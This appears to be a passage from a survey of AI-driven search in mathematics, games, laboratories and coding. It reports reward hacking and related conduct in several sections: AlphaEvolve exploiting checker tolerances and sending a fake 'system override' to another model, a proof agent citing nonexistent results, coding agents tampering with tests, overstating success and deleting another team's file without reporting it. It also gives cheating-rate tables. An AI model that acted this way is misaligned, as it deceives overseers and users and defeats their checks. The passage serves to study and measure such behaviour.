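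A long search can also find and exploit flaws in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. Georgiev and colleagues describe this "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve. For example, if the code checked only at certain points that a function was positive, the function could go negative between them. For a problem about equal distances, the first version of the checker counted distances as equal if they differed by less than a tiny tolerance, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, where the differences were too small to count. In a logic puzzle where a cheaper language model played the characters, the winning program sent that model a fake "system override" ordering it to tell the truth.

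False acceptances do the most damage on hard problems, where correct attempts are rare. Evolutionary search makes this worse because a program that exploits a flaw in the check gets a high score, so later programs are more likely to be built from it. Independent attempts avoid this because they don't build on earlier programs.

The remedy is to score conservatively. For the sofa problems, the team counted only the parts of a shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. Scores that combine several goals can also be exploited. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's users, warns that the system may raise only one easy part of a weighted score, or break a rule whose penalty is too small.

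A score should also reward partial progress, for the same reason that clicking dials helped the burglar in the section on mathematical models. In a search for cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs, because it improved as the cylinders moved closer together.

### Two simple baselines

None of this shows that the archive and the choice of parents matter. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether they do in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* by comparing evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods.

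The first, independent sampling, is resampling that keeps the highest-scoring program. The second, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs, then puts a random selection of those that ran successfully into the prompt for the next batch. It repeats this for a few batches and may then start over. Both methods use scores only to pick the best-scoring program at the end, not to decide what the model sees.

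The main opponent was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, which is not open to outside researchers for this kind of test. Each method had $20 per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models on nine problems from AlphaEvolve's original paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and sequential sampling did so on six. Separating the ties gives a less dramatic picture:

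| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

On the 26-circle problem, ShinkaEvolve reached a total radius of 2.63598, sequential sampling 2.63590 and independent sampling 2.632. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so another run might well have changed a few of these results.

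In sequential sampling, the model still sees earlier programs when it writes new ones, so the method's success is evidence against elaborate parent selection but not against iteration. Independent sampling, which has no iteration, did worse. The gap was wider on ten machine-learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each, where sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on six and independent sampling beat it on two. But on ten optimisation problems from programming contests, where each method wrote 50 programs per problem, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Seeing earlier programs therefore helps on some kinds of task but adds little on others.

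How people set up a problem often mattered more than any of the search methods. In one of the nine problems, an "uncertainty inequality", the aim is to make a bound as small as possible. With the usual formulation, every method lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, so the new formulation gained about 20 times as much as the search had. Prompts also mattered. ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in three runs out of three with many expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them.

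Noisy scores are also a problem. In one experiment, each method designed a *scaffold*, a fixed series of calls to a small model, for answering competition mathematics questions. Every automatic search chose a scaffold that did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote. The searches had tested each scaffold on a small set of questions, so the top scorer was often lucky. When the most promising candidates were retested more thoroughly, independent sampling chose a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

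These results leave open whether AlphaEvolve's own machinery is necessary. Its published results were better than those of sequential sampling on five of the nine problems, by a wide margin in one case. That task was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve fitted 593, while both baselines fitted 438. But its budget, though unknown, was probably much larger than $20, and its prompts probably contained more expert knowledge. Selection could still matter in long searches, where the archive has time to accumulate good ideas.

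### Rival systems at equal cost

Papers on other evolutionary systems do report clear gains at matched budgets. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) changed the third step of the loop so that the model writes several different programs in one reply, and more of them when progress stalls. They compared TurboEvolve with three other evolutionary systems on five mathematical problems and three tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics chips, using two Gemini models. TurboEvolve had the best score on 15 of the 16 combinations of task and model. Each run had a small budget of roughly $1 to $10.

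In a control that comes closer to explaining the gain, they replaced each joint request with separate requests from the same parent program. After about 800 programs each on the uncertainty inequality, the joint method averaged 0.331 and the separate requests 0.347, where lower is better. The model apparently wrote more useful alternatives when its earlier ones were in the context. The control covers only one problem and one model. Both versions also used an evolved archive, so it doesn't compare evolution with fresh attempts.

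CodeEvolve got the best result on six of nine problems when compared with the open-source systems ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, using the same models and budgets. But sequential sampling had also matched or beaten ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems in a separate study, although only about four problems were the same in both studies. Beating ShinkaEvolve is therefore not enough to show that a system's added complexity is worthwhile. Assumpção and colleagues removed CodeEvolve's components one at a time and concluded that its strength comes from how they interact, but a simpler system may still do as well.

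### Why proof checkers suit iteration

Most mathematical problems ask for a proof, which has no natural score. A person can check proofs, but this is slow. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT on a 42-year-old open question about an optimisation algorithm. The model kept producing wrong proofs with some useful steps. Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt. He told Quanta Magazine that a simplified version of the problem took about 12 hours over three days, and a full proof took a few more days.

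In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a compiler checks every step. The compiler rejects arguments with gaps, so false acceptances should be extremely rare as long as the theorem is stated correctly. When a step fails, the compiler returns an error message and shows what remains to be proved. The author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing part and have the compiler check the rest, so an agent can keep the finished parts and work on the gaps one at a time.

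Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran the largest published test, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Their agent attempted 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all stated in Lean. It solved nine, including two parts of a problem from 1970, and also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers.

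One of the nine shows how the partial checks help. It concerns the sums of two numbers, one written in base 3 using only the digits 0 and 1, and the other written in base 4 using only the same digits. The question, open since 1996, was whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to any large limit. The agent guessed that they don't and split its argument into smaller claims. AlphaProof, a specialised proving program, settled all but one. The agent judged the remaining claim too large and split it into three simpler ones. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved every part.

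This agent kept an archive of partial proofs and, because Lean's final verdict is only pass or fail, used a cheaper model to compare and rank the drafts. But when Tsoukalas and colleagues tried a basic agent on the nine solved problems, it solved all nine too. The basic agent edited its proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again. If a session ended without a proof, the agent added a note to the draft on what it had learned, and the next session started from that draft. Separate copies of the agent shared no information.

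In a detailed cost comparison on six of the nine problems, the full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on two problems and about twice as expensive on the other four. The researchers had chosen the nine problems because the full agent solved them, which excluded any that only the basic agent could solve and makes the basic agent's results more impressive. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of agent. With smaller Gemini models, the basic agent solved none of the nine problems, and AlphaProof alone also solved none.

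Gideoni and colleagues cite this experiment as a sign that their conclusion also holds for searches costing hundreds of dollars. The results on most of the problems support this, but the large savings on two of the hardest suggest that the added complexity is worthwhile when a simple loop does poorly.

Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute the basic agent's success partly to better models and partly to feedback from the compiler. But all their agents received that feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much the error messages helped. Measuring that would require comparing the agent with one that learns only whether each proof passed, and with fresh proofs on the same budget. The closest evidence is the olympiad experiment by Moshkov and colleagues, in which a round of revisions helped more than a round of fresh attempts. Those proofs were in ordinary prose and the criticism came from a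 model, so the result may not carry over to Lean.

The failures show the value of strict checking more clearly. In many failed runs, the agent moved the whole difficulty into one unproved claim that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and it kept doing this even when instructed not to. In others, it relied on unproved claims that it described as known results from the literature, but those results did not exist. A reader might miss either problem in a long prose proof, but in Lean the unproved claim is still marked "sorry", so the proof doesn't count.

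The remaining weakness is that the problem itself may be stated incorrectly. For two of the Erdős problems, the agent first proved a version that used the wrong notion of density, and the team had to correct the statement and run the agent again. For a problem from another list, it solved a version about real numbers, but the mathematician who posed the problem had meant complex numbers. For the sequence conjectures, the agent first had to prove that the Lean definition gave the correct first few terms, which catches some of these mistakes with little effort.

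### Navier–Stokes, elliptic curves and video games

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that they can, with speeds becoming infinite under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is around 100 years of agent time.

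These figures show what a very large search can do, but they don't separate the effect of scale from the strength of the model or the choice of method. A thousand agents might have achieved the same result in a month, or never. The origin of the method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The method's origin would affect how much of the result can be credited to the search, since even a short hint transformed AlphaEvolve's results on Nikodym sets.

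The search for high-rank elliptic curves is a purer case of searching for an example. An elliptic curve is a certain kind of cubic equation, and its *rank* is the number of independent solutions it has in fractions. Finding 32 such solutions, which a computer can check, proves that a curve has a rank of at least 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026.

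The searches built on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. They left open the main question of whether ranks have any limit. A record curve rules out any limit below its own rank, but neither finding another curve nor failing to find one can show whether a limit exists. The same restriction applied to AlphaEvolve's work with the 65 points.

A striking example in software is the work of hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games. A finished game contains machine code, which a processor can run but people can hardly read. The hobbyist, or now an AI agent, writes source code for one function, compiles it and compares the result with the original. Because the two must match exactly, this check almost never accepts wrong code, and a mismatch shows which instructions differ. Each function can be matched separately, so failing on one does not undo progress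 on another. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) says this work suits AI agents because the comparison is automatic.

By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild video game code, work that had previously taken volunteer teams years. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (October 2026) reports that on October 15 the people behind decomp.dev, a site for this community, announced they were closing it because AI had broken the community side of the work. Rebuilt code can match the original program exactly and still be very hard to read, because compiling discards the programmers' comments and most of their names for things.

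### Counting the failed searches

People report successful searches far more often than failed ones. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Few reports state how many problems were tried, which is needed to calculate a success rate. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, a 2026 paper, describes ten results by an internal OpenAI model on longstanding problems, but a list of successes can't show how often such a model succeeds. Neither can the agent count for Navier–Stokes or the rank record for elliptic curves.

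The AlphaEvolve study is better in this respect because the team reported every problem it tried, including some it tried only briefly. But the team chose the problems, mostly ones it could express as a score to improve, so the 23 improvements out of 67 problems are not a success rate for mathematics in general.

Tsoukalas and colleagues give the clearest success rate, because they ran their agent on every Erdős problem then available in a public collection of Lean statements. It solved nine of the 353, or 2.5%. They put the cost of a solved problem at a few hundred dollars, but the agent tried about 39 problems for each one it solved. If the unsolved problems also cost $300 each, the total cost per success would be almost $12,000. The true figure could be higher, because the agent kept working on unsolved problems for up to 3,000 sessions.

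In another project, researchers used AI to screen 700 Erdős conjectures that a database listed as open, and 13 of these produced a notable result. The ratio of 13 to 700 is not a success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 include cases where the AI found an existing solution in the literature. Also, nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 conjectures were open.

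Epoch AI, a research group, raises the same problem, asking how many people have tried to solve Erdős problems with AI and which ones they tried. It has assembled 68 of these problems, stated in Lean, with a proof checker built to withstand deliberate cheating. Because the list is fixed in advance, anyone who runs a model on the whole set can report its failures as well as its successes.

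## Learning by acting in unfamiliar environments and laboratories

The searches in the previous section could tolerate thousands of failures because each trial used few resources and a program scored it exactly. In other problems, the solver has to discover the rules by acting, and each action uses up something, such as a move, a sample or a week of laboratory time. A good solver therefore needs few trials. The clearest test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions.

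### A game without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what players learned in the earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would have to learn from the game itself.

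One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells the player that the coloured cells form a maze, which of them the keys control, or what happens when the player meets a guard. In its prompt, a language model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should win.

Random play rarely succeeds. It wins the first level of another game, ls20, once in 355 tries, and that level is meant as a tutorial. For levels in general, the designers set a limit of one random win in 10,000 tries.

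### Counting actions against a human's

For each level a model completes, the score is

(human actions / model actions)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. The human number comes from ten members of the public who tried each game for the first time. It is roughly the median among those who finished the level. Reasoning and tool use don't count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves.

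Later levels have more weight in the game's score. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last and add up to 15. A model that completes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as a person, scores 25% on each of them. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% / 15 = 10%.

The claim that humans can solve every game means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one, not that a typical person finishes them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

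A score near zero shows only that a model didn't solve the game within a small number of moves. It might still be able to solve the game by trial and error with more moves. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level, but this limit hardly affects the results, because a model that finished at that point would score only 4%.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

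In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best ARC-AGI-3 score of any frontier model, at 0.5%. The next generation scored no higher, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for that model two weeks later.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% in a second setup that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard setup and was the first model to reach 100% in the second.

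| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 also come from Faisal. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't specify the setup, but the scores listed there for the other three models match their adapted scores.

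In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so it didn't solve the games by trying everything. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out the mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to go on needing many more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

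This is a big change from the first competition on these games, in the summer of 2025. The winning program scored 12.58% by learning to predict which actions would change the image, and the runner-up scored 6.71% by mapping the states it had visited. Both explored as widely as they could and relied on chance to reach a win.

### What the adapted setup changed

In the standard setup, the model must write down any information it will need later. OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's failed games and found that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans that led to them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves.

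The adapted setup keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it summarises the old part instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls *compaction*. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize later found the same pattern with GPT-6 Astra. On games that Astra solved in both setups, it was 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one.

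Forgetting earlier attempts slows any search. In the section on mathematical models, the burglar who forgot which settings had failed needed twice as many tries. Forgetting hurts a player of these games more, because one move can reveal a rule that applies for the rest of the game.

The result depends at least as much on the model as on the *harness*, the software that runs the model and passes it the game, although *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes it to the harness alone. The adapted setup contains no hints about the games, so the ability to work out their rules must come from the model. Better memory was not enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 38.3% with the same two settings, on public games that are easier than the ones behind Astra's 99.9%. Scores in the standard setup rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra,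 so the newer models are better even when they have to keep their own notes. The gap between the columns mostly measures how much a model's score drops when the software discards its reasoning.

In the adapted setup, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning-effort setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. In the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With reasoning turned off, there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, so part of the adapted setup's benefit probably came from a fuller record of the game.

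ARC Prize reports the two scores separately because the standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its provider designed for it. Someone choosing a model for long tasks will probably learn more from the adapted score, since that setup is closer to how the products run. The standard score may not have been perfectly neutral. The Decoder raises the question of whether ARC Prize ran OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had.

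### Tools for testing theories

Other teams gave the models tools for working out the rules. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while playing tu93, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols move, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. A wrong prediction is useful feedback here, even when the move didn't help win the level, because it shows which part of the theory needs changing.

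Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a system around this idea. The model writes the rules of the game as a program, tests the program against everything seen so far, and uses it to plan its moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the system scored 99% on the public games when the best official score was still low. The researchers used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. This somewhat inflates the 99%, because a player meeting a game for the first time has no such score to use.

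A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of particular games. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The first result shows that the model could read the screen and play well when given the right strategy, and the second shows that the strategy didn't carry over.

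*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry with a simpler form of memory. The agent tests its guesses about a game in short batches of actions and records the results in files, including the rules it has rejected. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a compressed open model on a single graphics card. The entries also relied on many other improvements, including extra training in some cases. Frieder attributes the result to the combination, so it is unclear how much the files contributed.

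### How much to explore

In an unfamiliar environment, a model must choose between using what has worked so far and trying something that might work better. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) treats ARC-AGI-3 as this kind of trade-off, because the score for a solved level is the square of the ratio of a person's action count to the model's. Suppose a person needs 20 actions for a level, and a model that starts playing at once solves it in 20 actions but only 30% of the time, for an expected score of 30%. If the model first spends 10 actions exploring, a success scores only (20/30)², or 44%, so exploring is worthwhile on that level only if it raises the chance of success above about 68%. What the model learns also helps on later levels, which count for more, so it makes sense to explore most at the beginning.

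These games are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one try can show what an action does. Most real trials are noisier. The standard model for this is the *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. Suppose a player has 100 plays to divide between two machines. One pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%, but the player doesn't know which is which.

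One strategy is to try each machine a few times and then stay with the one that paid out more often. After one try each, the player picks the worse machine 40% of the time. After ten tries each, the risk is about 19%, and after thirty it is about 6%. But half of these tries go to the worse machine, and each of those yields 0.2 fewer payouts on average than a try on the better one.

| Tries on each machine before choosing | Payouts lost in 100 plays | Payouts lost in 1,000 plays |
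|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 80 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 38 |
| 30 | 6.5 | 17 |

Of these choices, ten tries each works best for 100 plays, and thirty tries each works best for 1,000. Exploring more is worthwhile when more trials remain.

A player can do better by adjusting along the way, but not by always choosing the machine with the higher average so far. Bad luck on the worse machine does no lasting harm, but if the better machine happens to lose its first few plays, the player abandons it and never sees the evidence that would correct the mistake.

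Early language models often made this mistake. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play bandit problems under many different prompts. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and outside software gave it a summary of how often each option had paid out. It did not explore reliably when given the raw list of past results. As in the later ARC-AGI-3 result, the model did much better when software organised its memory.

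Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that small Gemma models settled too early on whichever option had looked best so far. The models could often describe the right strategy and still choose that option. Training by reinforcement learning made them explore more. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) tested models on a game in which players discover new elements by combining old ones. Most models discovered fewer elements than people did, but OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, discovered more.

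These results are consistent with reasoning training helping exploration, but a comparison of a few models can't establish this. The models are also all old. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a current model can explore efficiently when the rules are fixed and a single observation can be trusted. They don't show how well it would judge when to retry an option that failed by chance.

### Experiments that a model designs

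Laboratories have both unknown rules and noisy results. In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI describes a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs automated laboratories. The aim was to find a cheaper mixture of ingredients for cell-free synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of with living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, robots ran them, and the measurements went back to the model for the next round.

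The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. The best lowered the cost of making a standard test protein by 40% compared with the previous published record. People still handled the reagents and improved the laboratory procedures, and ordinary software checked that the robots could carry out each design.

The 40% improvement is real, but it doesn't show how much the language model contributed. A natural comparison is *Bayesian optimisation*, a conventional method that fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks the next mixtures where that model predicts a good result or is very uncertain. A fair test would give both methods the same robots, ingredients and number of mixtures, and a comparison with an earlier record is no substitute for that test. With 36,000 trials, a much simpler method might also have found a good mixture. GPT-5 could also read relevant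 papers, so some of its ideas may have come from the literature rather than the measurements.

The result also covers one protein and one production system. A mixture that suits this protein may work less well for others.

### When trials are slow, noisy or irreversible

When trials are slow, experimenters have reason to run many at once, even though some will be wasted. Suppose one of 1,000 temperature settings is right, and each trial shows whether its setting was too high or too low. Testing one setting at a time and halving the range after each result takes at most ten trials, but also up to ten rounds. With only two rounds, about 62 trials are enough, with 31 spread across the range in the first round and 31 in the remaining gap in the second. A single round can require 999 trials. If a round takes a week and a trial costs $10, the choice is between ten weeks and $100, two weeks and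 $620, or one week and nearly $10,000.

Slow or expensive trials also make it worthwhile to think longer before each one. A few dollars of reasoning adds little to the cost of a week of laboratory work, though it would be a lot for a retry that costs cents. Thinking longer can be worthwhile even when computing is the only expense. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at a cost of $48,090 with medium reasoning effort, and 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 with maximum effort, presumably because it wasted fewer moves.

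Measurement noise can make a change look like an improvement when it isn't one. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 new mixtures that are all exactly as good as the old one, and random error shifts each measurement by about 10% (one standard deviation). The best of the 100 will appear to be about 25% better, and a model that bases its next round on that mixture is building on random error. If the laboratory measures the top ten again, ten times each, and uses only the new results, the apparent gain of the best one falls to about 5%. That takes another 100 trials, which a team in a hurry may prefer to use for testing new ideas. Small real improvements also take many trials to detect. With the same error, distinguishing a 5% improvement from no improvement takes about 32 measurements of each mixture.

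Irreversible trials change the calculation most. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and ends the whole project with probability *q*, by using up the only sample or deleting the only copy of the data. Any other failure allows another attempt. The chance of succeeding eventually is

*p* / (*p* + *q*)

If *p* is 10% and *q* is zero, success is certain in the long run. If *q* is 2%, the chance of success can't exceed 83%, however many attempts the budget allows, and if *q* is 10%, it can't exceed 50%. False acceptances impose a ceiling of the same form because they also end the search early. When *p* is 10% and *q* is 2%, even the first attempt isn't worth making if the disaster is more than five times as bad as success is good.

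Mistakes do little lasting harm in ARC-AGI-3, where some games have an undo button, human testers could restart a level, and losing has no effect outside the test. ARC Prize points out that the games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. When trials are irreversible, a solver can make some of them reversible by working on a copy, or by planning inside a program that imitates the environment, as Zeng and colleagues' system does. But the program is only as good as the observations behind it, and the most important rule to learn, which action ends the game, is also the most damaging to observe.

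## Coding agents on practical work, with gamed tests and accumulating errors

A coding agent doing practical work has more freedom than a player in ARC-AGI-3, who can't change the rules or the score. The agent may work for hours in a folder that holds both the program and its tests, and it can often read, run and edit all of them. It may therefore pass the tests without doing the task. Over a long run, its early mistakes can also lead to later ones.

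### Why retries find loopholes

Suppose an agent can't solve a task, but each attempt has a 1% chance of passing the tests anyway, for instance by hard-coding 2.5 as the median of the list used in the test. The chance of at least one false pass is 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred.

The mathematical models discussed in their own section assumed a fixed rate of false passes like these, which limited what retrying could achieve. Here, the test stays the same but the agent learns more about what it checks from each failure message, so the chance of cheating may well rise with each retry. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that agents may also cheat more when they are stuck. *Reward hacking* is the usual term for scoring well in a way the task's designer did not intend. The institute campaigns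 on the dangers of AI and has a reason to stress bad cases, but the overview also includes contrary results.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this tendency with coding tasks that have no honest solution. A task would be impossible, for example, if its test contradicted the written instructions, because a program that followed them would fail. Any pass must be a cheat, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions. Frontier models of the time cheated frequently, and stronger ones generally cheated more. These rates don't carry over to ordinary work, where an agent that can pass honestly has less reason to cheat.

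### Cheating rates in December 2026

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table adds figures for the Claude models and Grok from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report on the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

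| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than gaming a test. Its definition includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

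Only the large differences between models are informative. With 25 scenarios, a model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, about the same as a model that cheats occasionally in all of them. A user whose work resembles that one scenario would see the first model cheat far more often than the second.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks and counted as cheating any action that the rules excluded. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 14.1% for the older GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models have much lower rates on Gray Swan's tracker, which could mean that the companies have reduced cheating or that the tracker's scenarios offer fewer opportunities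 for it.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero lists two studies in which they generally did, though the GPT models were an exception in one and the Claude models in the other. A third study, *SpecBench*, found the opposite. On Gray Swan's tracker, some of the strongest models cheat least. The Decoder reports that AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. That seems the most likely explanation for cheating rates that range from 0.8% to 62.8% among models released around the same time.

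### Reports from real use

These rates come from tasks that researchers designed, so they show how often a model cheats under known conditions but not how often users encounter cheating. Evidence from actual use has the opposite weakness. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories:

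- overeagerness: 43.4%
- destructive actions: 17.2%
- reward hacking: 6.0%
- tampering with tests: 1.2%

Nobody has verified the incidents or knows how many sessions passed without one. The 1.2% is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared with Gray Swan's rates. It probably understates tampering, because users notice a deleted file more readily than a weakened test. The collection does show that these behaviours occur outside laboratories. The classifier rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of the incidents and severe in 3.4%.

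Transcripts of real sessions are better evidence because they include uneventful sessions too. Rogero describes a study in which Transluce, a research organisation, searched coding transcripts for agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. These figures are closer to a true rate of misconduct in use, though they apply only to the people who contributed transcripts and the models they chose.

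Some reports are positive. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, by the programmer Dan Luu, describes a system at his company that turns customers' support requests into proposed code changes. People review every change, and so far they know of no false positives. One company's experience is weak evidence about others, but it is a reminder that a collection of complaints leaves out the work that went well.

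### Instructions, hidden tests and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this with three prompts, using 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the strictest prompt, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system.

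Kouremetis also reports that the instructions increased cheating in four models. With only 23 runs for each model and prompt, one or two runs could account for an increase. Smaller changes in wording have had weaker effects. In a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. All the published rates are multiples of five, which suggests small samples, so the rise to 95% may be chance.

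Hidden tests are a stronger safeguard, because an agent can't write a special case for an input it has never seen. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a folder where they could view and edit everything, including the test script. The researchers held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. They compared three ways to detect cheating: the hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model acting as judge.

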